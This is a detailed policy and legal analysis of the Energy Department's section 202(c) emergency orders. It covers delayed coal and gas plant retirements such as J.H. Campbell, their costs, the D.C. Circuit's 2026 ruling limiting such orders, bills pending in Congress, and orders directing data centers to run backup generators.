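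Wright based the first order mainly on NERC's summer assessment, which put MISO at "elevated" risk of running short of reserves. He also cited the closure of 1,575 MW of gas and coal generation since summer 2024 and MISO's statement that it needed more capacity. Michigan's attorney general, Minnesota, Illinois, and several environmental groups challenged this evidence. They pointed out that NERC had not put MISO in its high-risk category, that MISO had been at elevated risk or worse for years, and that MISO's latest auction had found enough capacity in every zone.

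DOE replied that "elevated" still meant that reserves could run short on an extreme peak day, or on a normal one with less generation than usual. It also argued that it could not wait until a blackout was imminent, because bringing back a retired plant can take far longer than a few days. The engineering argument seems right, since restarting a coal plant may be impractical once the workers have left and demolition has begun. But the same argument applies to almost any retirement in a region with tight reserves, including one that regulators have spent years planning.

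Events since then offer some support to both sides. In just under ten weeks from June 11, 2025, MISO issued alerts for its central region on at least 40 days. But storms and transmission limits, among other things, can cause alerts, and the only Energy Emergency Alert DOE cites from that summer was level 1, the lowest. MISO reached level 2 during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. Peak demand in both the summer and winter of 2025 met or exceeded NERC's extreme scenarios. Supplies were evidently tight, but DOE cites no level 3 alert in MISO's region. Campbell was available throughout, so these events don't show how MISO would have managed without it.

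The 2015 amendments limit orders like this one to 90 days, so DOE has had to keep renewing it. Wright issued the seventh Campbell order on November 13, 2026. If it runs to its end date of February 12, 2027, the series will have lasted 630 days, the same length as the Yorktown series. The Yorktown orders were meant to keep that plant available until a transmission line was ready, but the Campbell orders have no comparable end point.

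Wright's reasons have also become less temporary. In May 2025 he was concerned about the coming summer, especially August. By August 2026 he cited risks in every season and expected the emergency to continue "in subsequent years". A footnote in that order states that a coal plant in this position must keep operating for as long as the Secretary finds that a shortage exists and is likely to persist. Wright also acknowledged that NERC's latest winter assessment put MISO at normal risk in 2026, though at elevated risk in 2027.

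Campbell has been running as a fairly ordinary power plant, generating about 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January through May 2026, or roughly 28 percent of what it could have produced at full output. DOE presents this as proof that the region needs the plant, but it could equally mean that Campbell often sold power when the grid was in no danger. Congress told DOE in 2015 to restrict such orders to the hours needed to meet the emergency. As summarized in the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), the November order directs MISO to dispatch the plant economically "only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency". DOE's summary of the August order does not include that phrase.

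In the August order, Wright also specified that Campbell "shall not be considered a capacity resource", which means that it does not count toward the reserves that utilities must line up in advance. POWER, a trade magazine, reports that DOE had cited a survey projecting a capacity deficit in MISO's region of 1.4 GW in 2027 and 8.2 GW by 2030. Campbell's capacity almost exactly matches the 2027 deficit, but because the plant does not count, utilities still have to find that capacity elsewhere.

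The seventh Campbell order came about two months after the D.C. Circuit set aside an earlier one. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) maintains that the original emergency persists and cites Winter Storm Fern as evidence that the grid needs plants like Campbell. The Associated Press's *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026) describes the renewal as defiance of the court.

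### What Campbell has cost

Published figures for the cost of keeping Campbell open range from $80 million to more than $300 million. They cover different periods, and some are gross spending while others deduct what the plant earned by selling electricity.

The clearest figures cover May 23 to September 30, 2025. According to the environmental law group Earthjustice, Consumers spent $164 million running the plant and earned $84 million from MISO's market, for a net cost of $80 million. (Utility Dive reported $94 million in revenue with the same spending and net cost, but those numbers do not add up.) The net figure matters for cost recovery because Consumers Energy (2026), in its January 2026 filing with FERC, defined the cost of the first order as net of market revenue.

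Later reports are less clear about which measure they use. In May 2026, Rives (2026) reported a figure from Consumers' parent company in *CMS Energy reports $180M in costs for coal plant*. In November, Walton (2026) reported that the owner had spent more than $300 million, in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

Both reported figures are probably net costs. Net costs averaged about $610,000 a day in 2025. At that rate, they would have totaled about $190 million by the end of March 2026 and just over $300 million by the end of September, close to the reported figures. Gross spending at its 2025 rate would have reached about $390 million and $620 million by those dates. These estimates assume that each report covers costs up to the end of the previous quarter, but $180 million is too low to be gross spending for any plausible dates, since the plant had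 already spent $164 million in its first four months.

A net cost of $610,000 a day comes to over $220 million a year, far more than the $30 million a year Consumers had expected to save by closing the plant. Part of the difference may be the expense of reviving a plant the company had been preparing to shut down.

In August 2025, FERC allowed Consumers to recover its costs through MISO's charges. FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025) approved the company's proposal to spread the costs across MISO's northern and central regions, so customers outside Michigan also pay. The Organization of MISO States, which represents the region's regulators, had objected that people would pay for an order they had neither caused nor benefited from. DOE replied that section 202(c) does not require it to decide who pays, and that the process was supposed to refer that question to FERC.

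None of these figures fully accounts for costs and benefits. Campbell may lower market prices when it displaces a more expensive plant, and avoiding even one blackout could be worth a great deal. Wright says that keeping such plants available has prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives", but his announcement of the seventh order included no estimate of the benefit.

### The other six plants

DOE issued its second retirement-delay order on May 30, 2025, for two units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania that were due to close the next day. It added four coal plants in December 2025 and one more in June 2026. The table shows their status on December 5, 2026, when orders were in effect for all six plants.

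| Plant | Planned closing | First order | Orders so far | Latest order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddystone Units 3 and 4, Pennsylvania (gas and oil) | May 31, 2025 | May 30, 2025 | 7 | February 18, 2027 |
| Centralia Unit 2, Washington (coal) | End of 2025 | December 2025 | 4 | December 11, 2026 |
| Schahfer Units 17 and 18, Indiana (coal) | End of 2025 | December 2025 | 4 | December 18, 2026 |
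| Culley Unit 2, Indiana (coal) | End of 2025 | December 2025 | 4 | December 18, 2026 |
| Craig Unit 1, Colorado (coal) | End of 2025 | December 2025 | 4 | December 25, 2026 |
| Stanton Unit 1, Florida (coal) | June 2026 | June 4, 2026 | 3 | February 28, 2027 |

The two most recent renewals came after the court ruling. DOE announced one on November 20 (*Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic*, Department of Energy, 2026) and the other on November 30 (*Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida*, Department of Energy, 2026). DOE must decide about the remaining four plants by December 25.

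As with Campbell, the grid operators do not appear to have requested any of these orders, although PJM issued a supportive statement after the first Eddystone order. PJM did request DOE's orders for the Wagner plant in Maryland, asking for permission to run an oil-fired unit there beyond its operating limits. DOE generally used section 202(c) this way before 2025.

DOE has reused much of its reasoning from one plant to the next. In DOE's *Order No. 202-26-20*, which renewed the Culley order in March 2026, Wright used nearly the same sentence about MISO's "well-documented year-round resource adequacy concerns" that he used for Campbell. His defense of the first Schahfer order, in DOE's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*, also began with MISO's reports on year-round risk. Some repetition is natural because Culley and Schahfer are both in MISO's region. But a region-wide finding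 does little to explain why DOE needs a particular plant, and it could justify keeping almost any plant there running.

DOE says the country saved more than 17 GW of coal generation from going offline in 2025. Most of that must have come from plants whose owners changed their plans without an emergency order. DOE had five coal plants under retirement-delay orders by the end of the year, and even if all five were as large as Campbell, they would total about 7 GW.

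### Data centers as the justification

Data centers became more prominent in DOE's reasoning as the orders continued. DOE's summary of the first Campbell order does not list them among its reasons, but in September 2025 DOE defended the order by citing Executive Order 14262 and a MISO executive's congressional testimony about unexpected demand from "energy-hungry data centers".

By August 2026, data centers were central to the case for keeping the Campbell plant running. Wright cited NERC's January 2026 assessment, which found MISO at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years because data centers were driving up demand while older plants closed. He also noted that Consumers planned to supply 1 GW to a single new data center and had 9 GW of possible projects in its pipeline. This is evidence of future demand, though projects in a pipeline may never be built. Wright's observation that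 more than twenty AI companies operate in Michigan is much weaker evidence, because an AI company may have only an office that uses no more electricity than any other office.

In all of its retirement-delay orders, DOE keeps more supply available and takes the growth in demand as a given. If new data centers are causing the shortage, utilities could instead make them wait to connect until there is enough generation to supply them, but none of the orders takes that approach. The policy behind the orders goes further and treats AI as something the grid must serve. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted in the Campbell order, Trump argued that without enough coal power the country would lack the electricity for technologies "such as artificial intelligence".

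Stanton is the clearest example, because DOE relied partly on data centers that did not yet exist and might never be built. The Orlando Utilities Commission, a city-owned utility, runs the 465 MW unit. Howland (2026), in *DOE orders OUC's 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running*, reported that DOE wanted it online partly to help serve "potential data centers", even though Florida was only at "normal risk" for long-term energy adequacy. That is a lower risk rating than the ones DOE had cited for MISO.

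The closing date is also less clear than DOE's announcements suggest. Green (2026) wrote in *Trump Administration Emergency Order to Keep Florida Coal Plant Running* that the plant had been scheduled to retire in 2025, but DOE says the unit was about to enter an "extended cold shutdown" in June 2026. If that meant leaving it idle but intact, DOE's point that a retired plant is difficult to revive is weaker here than at Campbell.

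DOE has better evidence that Stanton is useful in cold weather. The unit generated 66,230 megawatt-hours between January 31 and February 6, 2026, or about 85 percent of its maximum for the week. The utility itself asked for emergency orders that week so that its plants could exceed their pollution limits. This evidence supports having the unit available during a severe freeze, and the latest order covers the winter. It is much weaker support for the first order, which ran from June to September.

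Public interest groups sued over the Stanton orders in August (Clark, 2026, *Groups sue over DOE order to keep Florida coal plant running*). The Environmental Defense Fund has estimated that the orders cost ratepayers $25.6 million (Green, 2026, *Trump Orders to Keep Florida Coal Plant Running Cost Ratepayers Millions*). This is an outside estimate, whereas the Campbell figures come from the plant's owner. The Fund is among the groups challenging the Campbell orders.

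## What counts as an emergency after the 2026 appeals court ruling?

DOE has justified its orders delaying plant retirements by pointing to shortages that might arrive in a later season or year. On September 11, 2026, three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously ruled that this was not enough. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), usually shortened to *Michigan v. Department of Energy*, is the first ruling on any of these orders. It limits section 202(c) to supply shortfalls that need immediate action from DOE itself. Since the ruling, DOE has asked the full court to reconsider and has renewed its orders for all seven plants.

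### What each side argued

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups including the Sierra Club brought the case. They challenged only the first order for the J.H. Campbell plant, which expired in August 2025. Consumers Energy, the plant's owner, joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs.

In that first order, DOE found an emergency in parts of the Midwest because of a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities and "other causes". It argued that judges should largely defer to this finding because Congress let the Secretary act whenever he "determines that an emergency exists" and choose the remedy that is best "in its judgment". In its March 2026 brief, according to Utility Dive, DOE argued that the Secretary has discretion over what qualifies as an emergency and that an emergency need not be imminent. At the May 15 hearing, DOE added that it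 need not wait for a blackout and that the Secretary alone judges how much risk is too much (Rives, 2026).

The statute gives DOE some support because it lists a shortage of generating facilities, which can exist long before anyone loses power, and applies the word "sudden" only to demand. DOE also made the practical point that a closed coal plant is hard to revive.

The challengers replied that an emergency is sudden and imminent. They also argued that DOE may use the section only when no alternative is available, as Inside Climate News reported from the hearing. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing*, which opposed the Eddystone orders, proposed an even stricter test that would limit the power to "imminent, certain" shortfalls. Requiring certainty seems too strict, because grid operators work with probabilities, and even an order issued the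 day before a heat wave depends on a forecast.

DOE's position had no obvious limit. If the Secretary alone decides how much risk is too much, almost any long-term worry about the power supply could qualify as an emergency. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about the limits of the power, and Judge Robert Wilkins raised climate change. The concern applies to both political parties. The Congressional Research Service points out that supporters of low-emission power plants might also favor extended emergency orders, justified by long-term environmental harm.

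### The word "emergency"

Pillard wrote the court's opinion, which Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan and Wilkins joined. The opinion starts with the text of section 202(c). In the court's view, its plain meaning covers an identified risk of a substantial energy shortfall that calls for immediate action. When such a risk exists, the section lets DOE briefly compel generation or connections.

The statute's wording supports the court's reading. The Secretary must find that an emergency exists "by reason of" a shortage or another listed cause, so a shortage alone is not enough. DOE's reading came close to treating a shortage as an emergency in itself. If tight reserves in a region are an emergency for as long as they last, Congress had no need to include the word "emergency" alongside the list of causes.

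The text does not fully settle the case, though. DOE could argue that it had to act immediately in May 2025 because Campbell was eight days from closing, even if the shortage was further off. The court responded mainly by looking to the rest of the Federal Power Act to decide who should have acted.

### Sections 202(a), (b) and (c)

Section 202 provides three ways to get electricity to where it is needed. They differ in who starts the process and how much the government can compel.

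| Provision | Who starts the process | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202(a) | Utilities, with federal encouragement | Voluntary coordination of supply, now through regional grid operators such as MISO | The government cannot compel anyone to take part |
| 202(b) | A state commission or a utility, by applying to FERC | An order that a utility connect to another system and sell or exchange energy | FERC must give notice and a chance for a hearing, and cannot make the utility enlarge its power plants or impair service to its own customers |
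| 202(c) | DOE, with or without a request | Temporary orders for connections, generation, delivery, interchange or transmission | There must be a war or an emergency |

States and utilities plan together under section 202(a), and they can ask FERC for help under 202(b). DOE steps in under 202(c) to avert an emergency that those methods have not dealt with. The court took this sequence as strong evidence that Congress meant 202(c) to be "essentially the last alternative among the three".

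The order of the subsections is fairly weak evidence by itself, since legislators often list several powers without ranking them. The differences in procedure are more persuasive. Under 202(b), FERC has to hear from the utilities and states that an order would affect, while DOE can issue an order under 202(c) without hearing from them. If a shortage lasting several years counted as an emergency, DOE could use 202(c) to avoid the safeguards in 202(b), which would then protect a utility only if DOE chose not to get involved.

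However, unlike 202(b), 202(c) explicitly covers "generation". DOE has no equivalent power under 202(b) to keep a plant running, so it was not simply using 202(c) to avoid a more suitable procedure. The court would presumably reply that Congress left this power out of 202(b) because decisions about generation belong to the states.

### State control over power plants

The court gave considerable weight to the history of electricity regulation. For almost a century, states have decided which power plants companies must build, expand or shut down within their borders, and the Federal Power Act preserved that authority. States are also responsible for planning ahead so that supply does not run short. The court therefore held the view that DOE should intervene only rarely, when the states, their utilities and the regional grid operators are "unable or unwilling to respond".

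People who filed a brief in the case had made the same point. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) argues that DOE has no power to make local decisions about long-term supply or the mix of energy sources. The court was similarly concerned that DOE's interpretation would let the department choose its preferred power sources in Michigan, or presumably any other state, without taking any of the steps that state planning requires.

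Campbell was a good case for the challengers on this issue. Michigan's utility commission and MISO had approved the closure after finding that the replacement sources would meet reliability standards and more than make up for the lost generation. It was therefore hard to argue that Michigan had ignored the problem, though DOE disagreed with the state's solution.

The court was less careful about the history of section 202(c). It wrote that the government had always used the section for short-term crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather, but the 1966 Crisp County order lasted almost six years and the Yorktown orders lasted well over a year. DOE's 2025 orders stood out because nobody had asked for them, whereas the District of Columbia's utility commission had requested the Potomac River order. This history supports the court's point about respecting local regulators more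 than it supports a strict limit on how long an emergency can last.

### The test

The court held that section 202(c) applies where DOE identifies "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply". That risk must also call for "immediate action by DOE in particular", rather than action by the states.

The court's standard is a compromise between the two sides on timing. DOE needs to show only a risk of a blackout, so it does not have to wait for one or prove that one will happen. The action has to be immediate, but the court did not say the harm must be. A Secretary could probably act in July to prevent a blackout expected in August if waiting would make the blackout unavoidable.

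The words "by DOE in particular" are much harder to satisfy. Even if someone had to decide about Campbell before May 31, 2025, Michigan could have done so. MISO also has a procedure for keeping a retiring plant open when the local grid needs it, and MISO had found no such need at Campbell. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the opinion as saying that planned retirements do not qualify as emergencies and that state regulators should handle them.

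The ruling is less clear about states that fail to act. The court allowed for federal intervention when states are "unwilling" to respond, and DOE could argue that this includes a state that lets a plant close despite DOE's warnings. The facts of the Campbell case suggest otherwise, since Michigan had considered the risk and reached its own conclusion. A state that refused to look at the evidence would be a harder case, as would TVA's service area, where no state commission is responsible for the utility's supply planning.

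Later in the opinion, the court used a slightly different phrase, "a grid-reliability risk" that needs an immediate response from DOE. Reliability can be broader than supply. A very large customer whose demand swings sharply might threaten the grid's stability even when there is plenty of generation. The formal holding refers to inadequate supply, so a lawyer who wanted to use the section against such a customer would have to argue that the two phrases mean different things. Judges would probably be skeptical, though the question has not come up.

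### Deference, "other causes" and the remedy

For forty years, judges often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to find the best reading themselves. In the Campbell case, the panel worked out the meaning of "emergency" itself from the statute's text, structure and history, and concluded that section 202(c) is "best read" more narrowly than DOE proposed.

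DOE keeps considerable discretion within those limits to find facts and, once an emergency exists, to choose a remedy. The panel ruled that the circumstances DOE had identified did not justify using the section. That conclusion concerns the law more than the quality of DOE's forecasts, so DOE could persuade a court that a region is heading for a shortage and still lose if preventing that shortage is the states' job.

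The Campbell order failed even though DOE had cited the catch-all phrase "other causes." Under the court's test, the harm has to come from an inadequate electricity supply, whatever made it inadequate. "Other causes" can therefore still cover a cyberattack or an earthquake that disables power plants. The phrase would be hard to apply to a danger that leaves the power supply intact, which is a serious problem for any attempt to use section 202(c) against a dangerous AI system.

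The court vacated (canceled) the order, but the order had expired more than a year earlier, so canceling it neither closed Campbell nor ended the later orders. The remaining stakes from that first period are mostly financial. The 2015 amendments shield Consumers from environmental liability but do not mention its costs. According to the opinion, separate proceedings over those costs are pending at FERC.

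The court also warned that DOE's interpretation "invites frequent federal interventions" that could destabilize the energy market, as quoted in Howland (2026), *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*. This worry is reasonable because a company deciding whether to build a power plant needs some idea of which old ones will close, and it may hold back if DOE can keep any of them open at short notice. If fewer plants are built, the shortages that DOE uses to justify intervening could get worse.

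### The requests for rehearing

DOE had 45 days to ask all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026) reported the request on October 27, around the deadline. A majority of the active judges must vote for a rehearing, and the court grants very few.

Some states support DOE. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*, a coalition led by West Virginia urged the full court to take the case, arguing that the panel had improperly limited DOE's powers "at a hard moment for the grid". States can have reason to defend federal control over power plants, because one state's decision to close a plant can raise prices and the risk of shortages for its neighbors on the same grid. The panel answered that regional grid operators already exist to deal with this, and MISO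 had approved Campbell's closure.

Daly (2026) reported in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* that, as of mid-November, the D.C. Circuit had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Until it decides, the court will normally withhold its mandate, the document that gives a ruling formal effect. The dispute could eventually reach the Supreme Court.

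### Seven more orders

DOE renewed its order for the Centralia plant in Washington on the day of the ruling. It renewed the orders for Schahfer and Culley a week later and the one for Craig on September 25. Campbell, Eddystone and Stanton followed in November.

Daly calls the new Campbell order defiance of the court, which fairly describes DOE's attitude but is a little imprecise legally. The panel canceled one expired order but did not forbid DOE to issue others, and each new order stands until DOE withdraws it or a court suspends or cancels it. However, DOE is repeating the kind of action that the court has just found unlawful, for the same plant.

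The limit on running hours in the November Campbell order had already appeared in the September order for Craig, according to Department of Energy summaries. The limit does not address the D.C. Circuit's objection, which was about whether an emergency existed.

The appeals procedure lets DOE delay court review. If opponents of the seventh Campbell order had asked DOE for a rehearing on November 16, the first business day after it was issued, DOE could have kept them out of court until December 16 by not responding. That would leave about eight weeks before the order ends on February 12, 2027. Judges could suspend the order in that time, but they could not complete the kind of full review that took more than a year in the first case. Walton reported that environmental groups were "evaluating all legal options".

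### The other plants

Challenges to the orders for most of the other plants were already pending when the panel ruled. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) reported in June that the D.C. Circuit had put the challenges involving Centralia, Culley, Schahfer and Craig on hold until it decided the Campbell case. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* lists an Eddystone case in the same court. The Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising and the Sierra Club have filed a petition challenging the first Stanton order.

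The Craig case is unusual because two of the plant's owners brought it. In their *Petition for Review* (2026), Tri-State and Platte River ask the court to review DOE's order of December 30, 2025, which required them and their co-owners to keep the Colorado coal unit available. Consumers mainly wanted its money back, but these owners are contesting the order itself. DOE was still rejecting objections to the Craig order in June 2026, less than three months before it lost the Campbell case.

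If the ruling stands, DOE will probably lose most of these cases, because the basic facts are similar. DOE's position may be particularly weak for Centralia, because Washington's legislature had set the end of 2025 as the deadline for the plant to stop burning coal. DOE could try to distinguish Eddystone by pointing to PJM's supportive statement. But PJM had approved that retirement too, and it supported the order after the fact rather than requesting it.

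### How far the ruling reaches

A published decision by one panel binds later panels of the D.C. Circuit unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Other federal appeals courts can disagree, but section 313 lets anyone with a valid challenge to a section 202(c) order file it in the D.C. Circuit, wherever the power plant is, so opponents of future orders will have a strong reason to file there.

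The ruling is much less of a threat to the orders that grid operators request during heat waves and winter storms. Those orders last for days and respond to a specific forecast. They also have to come from DOE, because plants and backup generators may need to exceed federal pollution limits, and a state cannot suspend federal law on its own. DOE kept issuing such orders after the ruling, including two in the following week and another for PJM in October.

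The panel did not need to interpret the war trigger, because DOE had not relied on it. It is unclear whether a wartime order would have to pass the same test, or whether the war itself would take the place of an emergency. The case also did not raise whether DOE can order anyone to stop delivering electricity, since DOE had ordered a plant to stay available.

### Two bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of these questions by rewriting section 202(c), and members have introduced two bills that would narrow it. The Congressional Research Service describes their terms.

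The No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act (S. 4337), a Senate bill, would let DOE delay a plant's closure only if the grid operator requested the delay and there was no other way to meet the emergency. DOE would also have to consider the effect on customers' bills before extending an order. The Campbell order would probably have failed the requirement for a grid operator's request.

The Energy Bills Relief Act (H.R. 7977), which is in the House, would allow orders only for emergencies that already exist or "will occur within 6 months". Every order would expire after 90 days, including those that raise no conflict with environmental rules. The bill would also make companies' compliance costs public.

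H.R. 7977's timing rule may be easier for DOE to meet than the court's standard. In May 2025, Wright was worried about that summer, well within the bill's six-month limit. The first Campbell order could have met that limit if he could show that a shortage would occur, not merely that it might. His later arguments about 2027 and beyond would not. The timing rule also applies regardless of whether a state could have handled the problem instead, which was the most important issue in court.

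Neither bill is likely to pass in its current form. Both will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Any new version would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, and Trump has directed DOE by executive order to use section 202(c) to keep plants open. Legislation would matter less if the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, because the ruling already gives opponents of the orders much of what S. 4337 would. If the full court or the Supreme Court reverses the ruling, changing the statute would be their main remaining option.

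## What have emergency orders required of data centers so far?

The orders for Campbell and the other six plants keep more generation available. In January 2026, DOE also began using section 202(c) to let grid operators direct data centers and other large customers to run their own backup generators. By mid-November, DOE had issued 15 such orders and extended four of them. Grid operators have hardly used them. The only confirmed use was about 300 MW in Florida in February, and there is no sign that any frontier training cluster has switched to backup power because of an order.

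### The letter of January 22

As Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the policy on backup generators in a letter to the country's reliability coordinators and balancing authorities (Department of Energy, *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies*, 2026). A grid operator that expected an emergency could notify the department "even merely by phone call". If Wright agreed after reviewing the facts, he would authorize the operator to direct backup generators to run as a last resort before a level 3 alert, the stage at which firm load is interrupted. He added that it would be inappropriate to make hospitals or military installations run theirs early in an emergency.

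The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026) put unused backup generation nationwide at more than 35 GW. DOE did not break the figure down, so the share at data centers is unclear.

The orders would also free less than 35 GW for other customers. Dedicated plants at data centers and factories generally do not send electricity back to the grid (Bloomberg Government, *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm*, 2026), so a site that switches to its own generators helps only by the amount it stops drawing, however large its generators are. AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so 35 GW of backup sized to match that capacity would relieve the grid of 21 to 28 GW, or somewhat more on a hot afternoon when cooling systems use more power.

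### Fifteen orders

ERCOT received the first order. On Saturday, January 24, it expected demand of about 84,000 MW on Monday morning, well above its winter record. In its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026), ERCOT sought authority over customers that the Department of Energy (DOE) would identify to it as having backup generators, which suggests that ERCOT had no complete list of its own. Wright signed DOE's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026) on Saturday evening. PJM and Duke Energy, the main utility in the Carolinas, received similar orders two days later.

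The table is based on the Department of Energy's list of its 2026 orders and combines each order with its extension. SPP, the Southwest Power Pool, runs the grid across much of the Great Plains.

| In effect, 2026 | Operator or utility | Reported use of backup generators |
|---|---|---|
| January 24–27 | ERCOT | None |
| January 26–February 2 | PJM | None |
| January 26–February 3 | Duke Energy | None reported |
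| January 31–February 3 | Florida Municipal Power Agency | Part of about 300 MW used in Florida |
| January 31–February 6 | Orlando Utilities Commission | Part of about 300 MW used in Florida |
| May 18–20 | PJM | None |
| June 30–July 7 | PJM | None, after a warning on July 2 |
| July 14–21 | PJM | None |
| July 20–21 | SPP | None reported |
| July 26–August 10 | SPP | None reported |
| September 1–8 | PJM | None reported |
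| September 3–8 | Duke Energy Carolinas | None reported |
| September 17–18 | PJM | None reported |
| September 18–21 | Duke Energy Carolinas | None reported |
| October 13–16 | PJM | None reported |

The Florida orders were unusual. According to DOE's summaries, they let certain backup generators run at full output despite emissions limits. The summaries do not mention any power to make customers run the generators.

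Wright's findings also narrowed over the year. In the January orders for ERCOT, PJM and Duke, he declared an emergency "this winter across the continental United States". A claim that broad would be hard to defend after the Campbell ruling, though each order also cited a specific storm. In May he limited the finding to PJM's region and three days. Since mid-July, DOE has combined backup-generation orders with the older type of order that lets power plants exceed their pollution limits.

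Three of the four largest AI clusters in Epoch AI's ranking are in regions where one of these orders has applied. New Carlisle and Meta's Ohio site are in PJM, and Abilene is in ERCOT. The fourth, Colossus 2, is in TVA's area, where none of these orders has applied.

### The May order for PJM, clause by clause

Order No. 202-26-23, which Wright signed on May 18, is typical of these orders. It granted a request that PJM (2026) had made the day before, when PJM forecast reserves of less than 5,800 MW and told the Department of Energy that it could not meet its reserve requirement for May 18.

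Clause A authorizes PJM to direct "backup generation resources" at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. The term covers batteries as well as engines. PJM may do this only during a level 3 alert or just before one, and it can work through the local utilities.

Clause B "requires the operation" of those generators. PJM decides whether to call on them, but once it does, a data center has little choice. In January, PJM told its customers that identical wording was a requirement. DOE's authority to bind data centers is less certain than the wording suggests, given its 1981 assurance to factories with their own power plants. No data center has challenged that authority in court.

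Clause C exempts any generator "serving a critical reliability or backup need". The examples include defense sites, hospitals, 911 call centers, air traffic control, water treatment and gas pipelines, and the list ends with "other similar facilities". Training an AI model is unlike anything on that list. A data center that hosts an emergency dispatch system might qualify, and a company training a model for the military could argue that its data center does too.

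Clauses D, E and H deal with pollution. Generators may run only at the times PJM determines, their owners must keep up environmental monitoring and reporting as far as feasible, and the normal rules apply again when the order ends. In the January orders, DOE also stated that owners still had to pay emission fees and buy any required offsets, but the May order omits that sentence.

Under clause F, PJM has one day to give DOE a list of all the generators it directed to operate. The clause does not require anyone to publish the list.

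Clause G states that "rate recovery is available" and requires the affected companies to file any necessary tariff changes with FERC, but it sets no price. Under clause I, the generators do not count as capacity resources, so the order does not entitle their owners to the payments PJM makes to plants for promising to be available. Clause J ends the order at 11:59 p.m. on May 20 unless PJM asks for a renewal before then.

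PJM had also asked that the order expressly allow utilities to disconnect data centers from the grid so that the data centers would switch automatically to backup power. Wright let PJM call on the utilities "as needed" but did not mention disconnection. PJM could argue that opening a breaker is a way of implementing the order. A data center without enough backup would have a good counterargument, because the clauses are about running generators, not about cutting off customers.

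### How an instruction reaches a data center

PJM does not contact data centers itself. According to PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), which it published during the January storm, a general shortage of generation would lead to these steps:

1. PJM issues a level 1 alert, usually a day ahead.
2. It calls on customers who have agreed to cut their use, appeals to the public and declares level 2.
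3. It deploys its remaining resources, but holds back voltage reduction because that counts toward its reserves.
4. It warns transmission owners that it may need backup generators, and tells them how much relief it expects.
5. It instructs the transmission owners to act. They work with the local utilities, whose account representatives contact the customers.
6. It declares level 3 after the transmission owners report that efforts have been made to reach the data centers.

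The procedure relies heavily on phone calls. PJM can move to level 3 once the utilities have tried to reach the data centers, even if no generators have started. PJM warned that levels 2 and 3 can follow each other quickly and that it might issue some steps simultaneously. A customer that has switched to backup power must coordinate with the transmission owner before returning to grid power.

### What "curtail" means here

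News reports have often described these orders as permission to curtail data centers. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that PJM had approval to curtail data centers and other large loads as a last resort, and E&E News ran the headline *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. "Curtail" is accurate if it refers to the power a site takes from the grid, but readers can easily take it to mean that the computers have to stop. ERCOT was clearer in its request, writing that customers would use their backup generators "instead of grid power". No clause in the May order requires a data center to do less computing.

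Suppose a data center draws 500 MW, including cooling, and has enough backup generation to cover all of it. When PJM calls on the data center's backup generators, batteries keep the chips running until the engines get up to speed. The site's draw from the grid falls from 500 MW to zero, and other customers can use that power.

If the same site has backup for only 300 MW, or 60 percent of its load, the result depends on how the utility and the data center carry out the instruction.

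| Site and method | Drawn from grid | Generated on site | Load that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backup | 0 MW | 500 MW | 0 MW |
| 60% backup, and the site moves only the load its generators can carry | 200 MW | 300 MW | 0 MW |
| 60% backup, and the utility disconnects the whole site | 0 MW | 300 MW | 200 MW |

The May order fits the middle case best, because it requires the generators to run but does not forbid the site from drawing the other 200 MW from the grid. This assumes that the site's wiring lets some halls run on generators while the rest stay on the grid. The last case would be more useful to a grid operator short of power, because it frees 500 MW instead of 300 MW. But it is the only case that interrupts computing, and it depends on the disconnection authority that PJM requested and Wright did not expressly grant.

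A shortage could still get bad enough for PJM to shed firm load after using the generators. Any resulting interruption to a data center would be ordinary load shedding, which PJM could carry out without a DOE order.

### How close operators have come to using the orders

ERCOT did not call on any backup generators in January. PJM did not need its winter order either, according to a report quoted by the Cape Gazette.

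The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) credits the emergency orders with about 300 MW of backup generation in Florida on February 2. More than 100 local entities took part, averaging less than 3 MW each, and a utility confirmed that hundreds of Publix supermarkets had used their generators. This shows that backup generators can help a grid in trouble, but it is weak evidence of how a data center hundreds of times larger would respond to an instruction.

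DOE also called the winter orders "the largest demand response program in American history". That could be true only of the capacity operators were allowed to call on. On a single day in July, PJM's ordinary demand response program, which pays customers to use less electricity, delivered roughly twenty times as much as Florida's generators.

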